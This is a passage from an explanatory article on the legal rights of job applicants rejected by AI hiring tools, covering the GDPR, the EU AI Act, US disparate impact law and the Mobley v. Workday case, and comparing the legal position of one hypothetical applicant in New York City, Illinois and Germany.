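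For the micro1 job described earlier, the employer could tell a rejected developer, "You needed at least Mid-level in three skills, and the software rated you Junior in CSS." She could then check the transcript for her answer about CSS, whereas she would learn nothing from "Our AI considers your skills and experience." The employer could give the specific explanation without revealing how the vendor's model works.

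### A second look by a person

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such a decision only on the basis of a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent, as UK law also used to require. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

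An employer can try to avoid this by having a recruiter click "reject" on whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but the reasoning should cover interview scores. If recruiters open only the files of people who pass, everyone else has arguably received an automated decision, and the vendor that produced the score may share responsibility for it.

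Britain has relaxed that rule for most hiring and relies mainly on safeguards after the decision. The employer must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request and let her contest the result. These rights apply when no human was *meaningfully* involved. The ICO found that employers don't always recognise their own decisions as automated, so an applicant shouldn't rely on their word. She can ask what the reviewer looked at and whether that person had the power to change the outcome.

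Most American applicants have no right to opt out of automated decisions or appeal them to a person. California's new privacy rules will let some applicants do so from January 2027, with exceptions for hiring tools that work as intended and don't discriminate.

### What the EU requires of the tool

Individual rights depend on applicants complaining, but the AI Act also regulates the tools directly. It classes recruitment AI, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, as *high-risk* because it can affect people's livelihoods and careers and repeat old patterns of discrimination. An AI interviewer that scores answers belongs in this class. A voice agent that only asks set questions might qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks, but not if it profiles people.

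The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for likely biases, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained staff with the authority to overrule it. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR's because it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated.

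These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. An applicant rejected in 2026 can more safely rely on the GDPR, because the rights it grants don't depend on that timetable.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines extend it to candidates during recruitment, which is sensible because applicants have even less power to object than employees. The ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. It therefore prohibits a tool that scores "enthusiasm" from an applicant's tone of voice, but appears to allow one that scores it from the words in a transcript, even though that score could be just as unfounded.

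Breaking these rules can lead to large fines, but the fines go to the state. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI, so applicants who want money still have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

### Compensation for discrimination

American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and it requires intent. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but has an adverse impact on one group, regardless of intent. Most claims about hiring software allege disparate impact, since few employers deliberately set up a model to reject women.

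Under Title VII, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, a disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a practice, such as an interview score, and shows that it caused a substantial disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the same purpose, and that the employer refused to adopt.

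An employer that has never checked whether its interview score predicts good work could lose at the second step. At the third step, an applicant with an accent might point to a speech recogniser that makes half as many mistakes as the employer's.

Chang cites a 1982 Supreme Court decision, *Connecticut v. Teal*, which lets applicants challenge an unfair stage of hiring even when the overall result is fair. For example, if an AI interview passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones, applicants who failed it can challenge it even if recruiters then favour Black finalists until the final hiring rates are equal.

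An applicant who wins a Title VII disparate impact case can get lost wages and a court order changing the practice, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages, which require intentional discrimination. She may also have trouble proving that she would have got the job. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) gives employers an easier defence, because they only need to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

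#### The federal retreat

The Trump administration has turned against disparate impact. The EEOC took its guidance on AI hiring tools off its website on 27 January 2025. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

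None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Applicants can still sue, and state agencies can still investigate. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never started its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the order, though it did file a brief supporting Mobley.

The federal retreat probably hurts applicants most when their cases would bring in too little money to attract a private lawyer. A federal investigator can demand an employer's records at no cost to the applicant. Without an investigator, the applicant has to find a law firm willing to pay for the statistical analysis.

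### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin's July opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring platform, and he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. While working at Hewlett Packard on contract, he applied for a job there whose requirements matched the work he was already doing, and the company rejected him the next month.

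Workday's tools mostly assess written applications. Some of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and according to the complaint, the platform integrated the pymetrics games that Bommasani and colleagues studied. The court's answer on vendor liability could apply to AI interviews, although the case isn't about them.

#### Can a software company be an "agent"?

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but didn't sue any of the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software. But federal discrimination law defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and Mobley argued that companies had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring.

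In July 2024 Judge Lin let that theory proceed. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. One rejection came in the middle of the night, which made it plausible that no human had made the decision.

She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and didn't tell the employers. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor couldn't be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

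Judge Lin rejected parts of Mobley's case. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", a term for businesses that find workers for employers.

#### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide *collective action* on the age claims, which let applicants aged 40 and over receive notice of the case and choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for preliminary certification a "low bar". Mobley had to allege that the applicants faced a common policy, Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them, but he didn't have to prove that it disadvantaged anyone.

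Reports of the ruling often mention 1.1 billion applications. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) describes these as applications rejected through Workday's system during the period, while Chang describes them as processed. The figure is a count of applications, not people, and does not show how many of them an AI feature scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

#### The 2026 rulings

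The next dispute was whether the ADEA lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims. According to HR Dive, Workday pointed out that two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, had held that it doesn't. Judge Lin sits in a different circuit and wasn't bound by them. On 6 March 2026 she ruled for the applicants (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, because that wouldn't end the case any sooner (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

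Workday could still raise the point on appeal after a final judgment. Appeals courts elsewhere have already rejected the applicants' position, so the age claim may be less secure than its survival so far suggests.

On 22 June Judge Lin also let most of the claims under California law proceed, including those of people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. The applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, note in the firm's *Class Action Weekly Wire* that she treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct, even if a particular employer wouldn't be liable under California law.

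The same ruling kept a claim by an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer. Judge Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition. The applicant now alleges that the tools pick up "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment. Duane Morris explains that Workday had objected only to the way the applicant added this allegation, so the judge was not endorsing the theory, although news reports made it sound that way. It remains open whether the software penalises gaps and whether that would be disability discrimination. Judge Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, also on procedural grounds.

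On 1 June, in another ruling that may matter more to future applicants, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, but the people suing it can't see those tests. Bussing advises employers to audit their hiring and, if they are worried, to involve a lawyer who can help "protect the information". That is reasonable legal advice, and it may encourage companies to test when they would otherwise be afraid to, but it also means applicants can't count on seeing the results.

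#### Did Workday's AI score these people?

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. Employers have to switch those features on. By Workday's count, 112 of the employers the plaintiffs describe had done so and nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from both groups.

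This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs if the count is right. An instant rejection shows that the decision was automated, but the software could have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit. Judge Lin's agency theory doesn't cover software that only applies the employer's own rules.

But the comparison proves less than Workday implies. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever features the employer used. A better test would compare the *share* of older applicants who passed screening with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained for the case don't record it. An expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates (Mobley's résumé lists his as 1995), if the data include them.

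Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she grants them, Mobley and the other named plaintiffs can continue with their own claims, but most of the 15,000 would have to sue separately or give up.

### When would an interview vendor be liable?

Chang proposes a test for whether a vendor is an agent, based on how much weight its software's output carries in the hiring decision. A vendor is an agent if its tool rejects people before any human sees them, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates. If the tool only makes recommendations, the answer depends on whether recruiters exercise their own judgement or approve nearly everything it suggests.

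Under this test, the vendor of PSG's voice agent would probably not be the employer's agent, because a recruiter rates the answers. If a tool's scores decide which interviews anyone reads, its vendor probably would be an agent, even if the contract calls the scores advisory. A vendor's promise that employers will never need to open a transcript may be evidence that it is their agent.

A good objection to this is that in ordinary law an agent acts under the control of the person who appointed it, and an employer can't control a model it isn't allowed to inspect. Chang answers that a *right* to control is enough, and that employers keep one because they can turn a feature off, audit its results, overrule it or end the contract. This is persuasive for a large employer, but a small firm on a standard subscription may have little practical control beyond the right to cancel.

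Vendors also warn that such liability would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. California has already adopted a similar rule in its October 2025 regulations, which define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system.

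An employer remains liable for its own hiring even if it blames the vendor. Suing the vendor helps applicants mainly because one case can cover a tool that hundreds of employers use, while suing a single employer leaves the tool in place at the others.

### One rejection in three places

Suppose a woman of 52 who grew up in Nigeria applies for a customer service job. A voice agent interviews her by phone for 20 minutes. Software scores the transcript, and the system automatically rejects everyone below 60 out of 100. She gets a rejection email that night and suspects the software transcribed her wrongly because of her accent. The table shows roughly what her legal position would be if she lived and applied in each place.

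| | New York City | Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | Yes, ten business days before | Yes | Yes |
| Her transcript and score | No general right | No general right | Yes, normally within a month |
| Review by a person | No | No | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| Main discrimination claim | Federal and city law | Federal and state law | General Equal Treatment Act |

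**In New York City**, she can look up the tool's bias audit, which covers race and sex but not age or accent. She can also write to ask what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. Neither the audit nor the answers would show whether the software misheard her. She could bring a claim based on national origin, race or age. For a federal claim, she must first file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 300 days. City law also covers disparate impact and lets her go straight to court, generally within three years. She could force the employer to hand over her transcript only once a case is under way.

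**In Illinois**, she could bring a claim under the 2026 amendment, which forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring. She wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The amendment also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. She would start by filing a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, generally within two years. The department can seek records from the employer, but she couldn't demand her score herself. The state's older law on AI video interviews doesn't appear to help her, since she was interviewed by phone.

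**In Germany**, the applicant can begin by requesting her data. If the transcript reads "managed a fool team" where the recording has "managed a full team", she can ask the employer to correct it and have a person reconsider her application. If the employer refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority. The employer would also have to justify automating the decision, and would struggle to rely on her consent, for the reasons European regulators give.

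If a rejected applicant would not have got the job even without the discrimination, German law caps her compensation for it at three months' pay. The deadline for claiming has long been two months from the rejection. The employer can take a month to send her data, or longer if the request is complex, so she should ask for it as soon as the rejection arrives. She may still have to make her claim before she has read the interview transcript.
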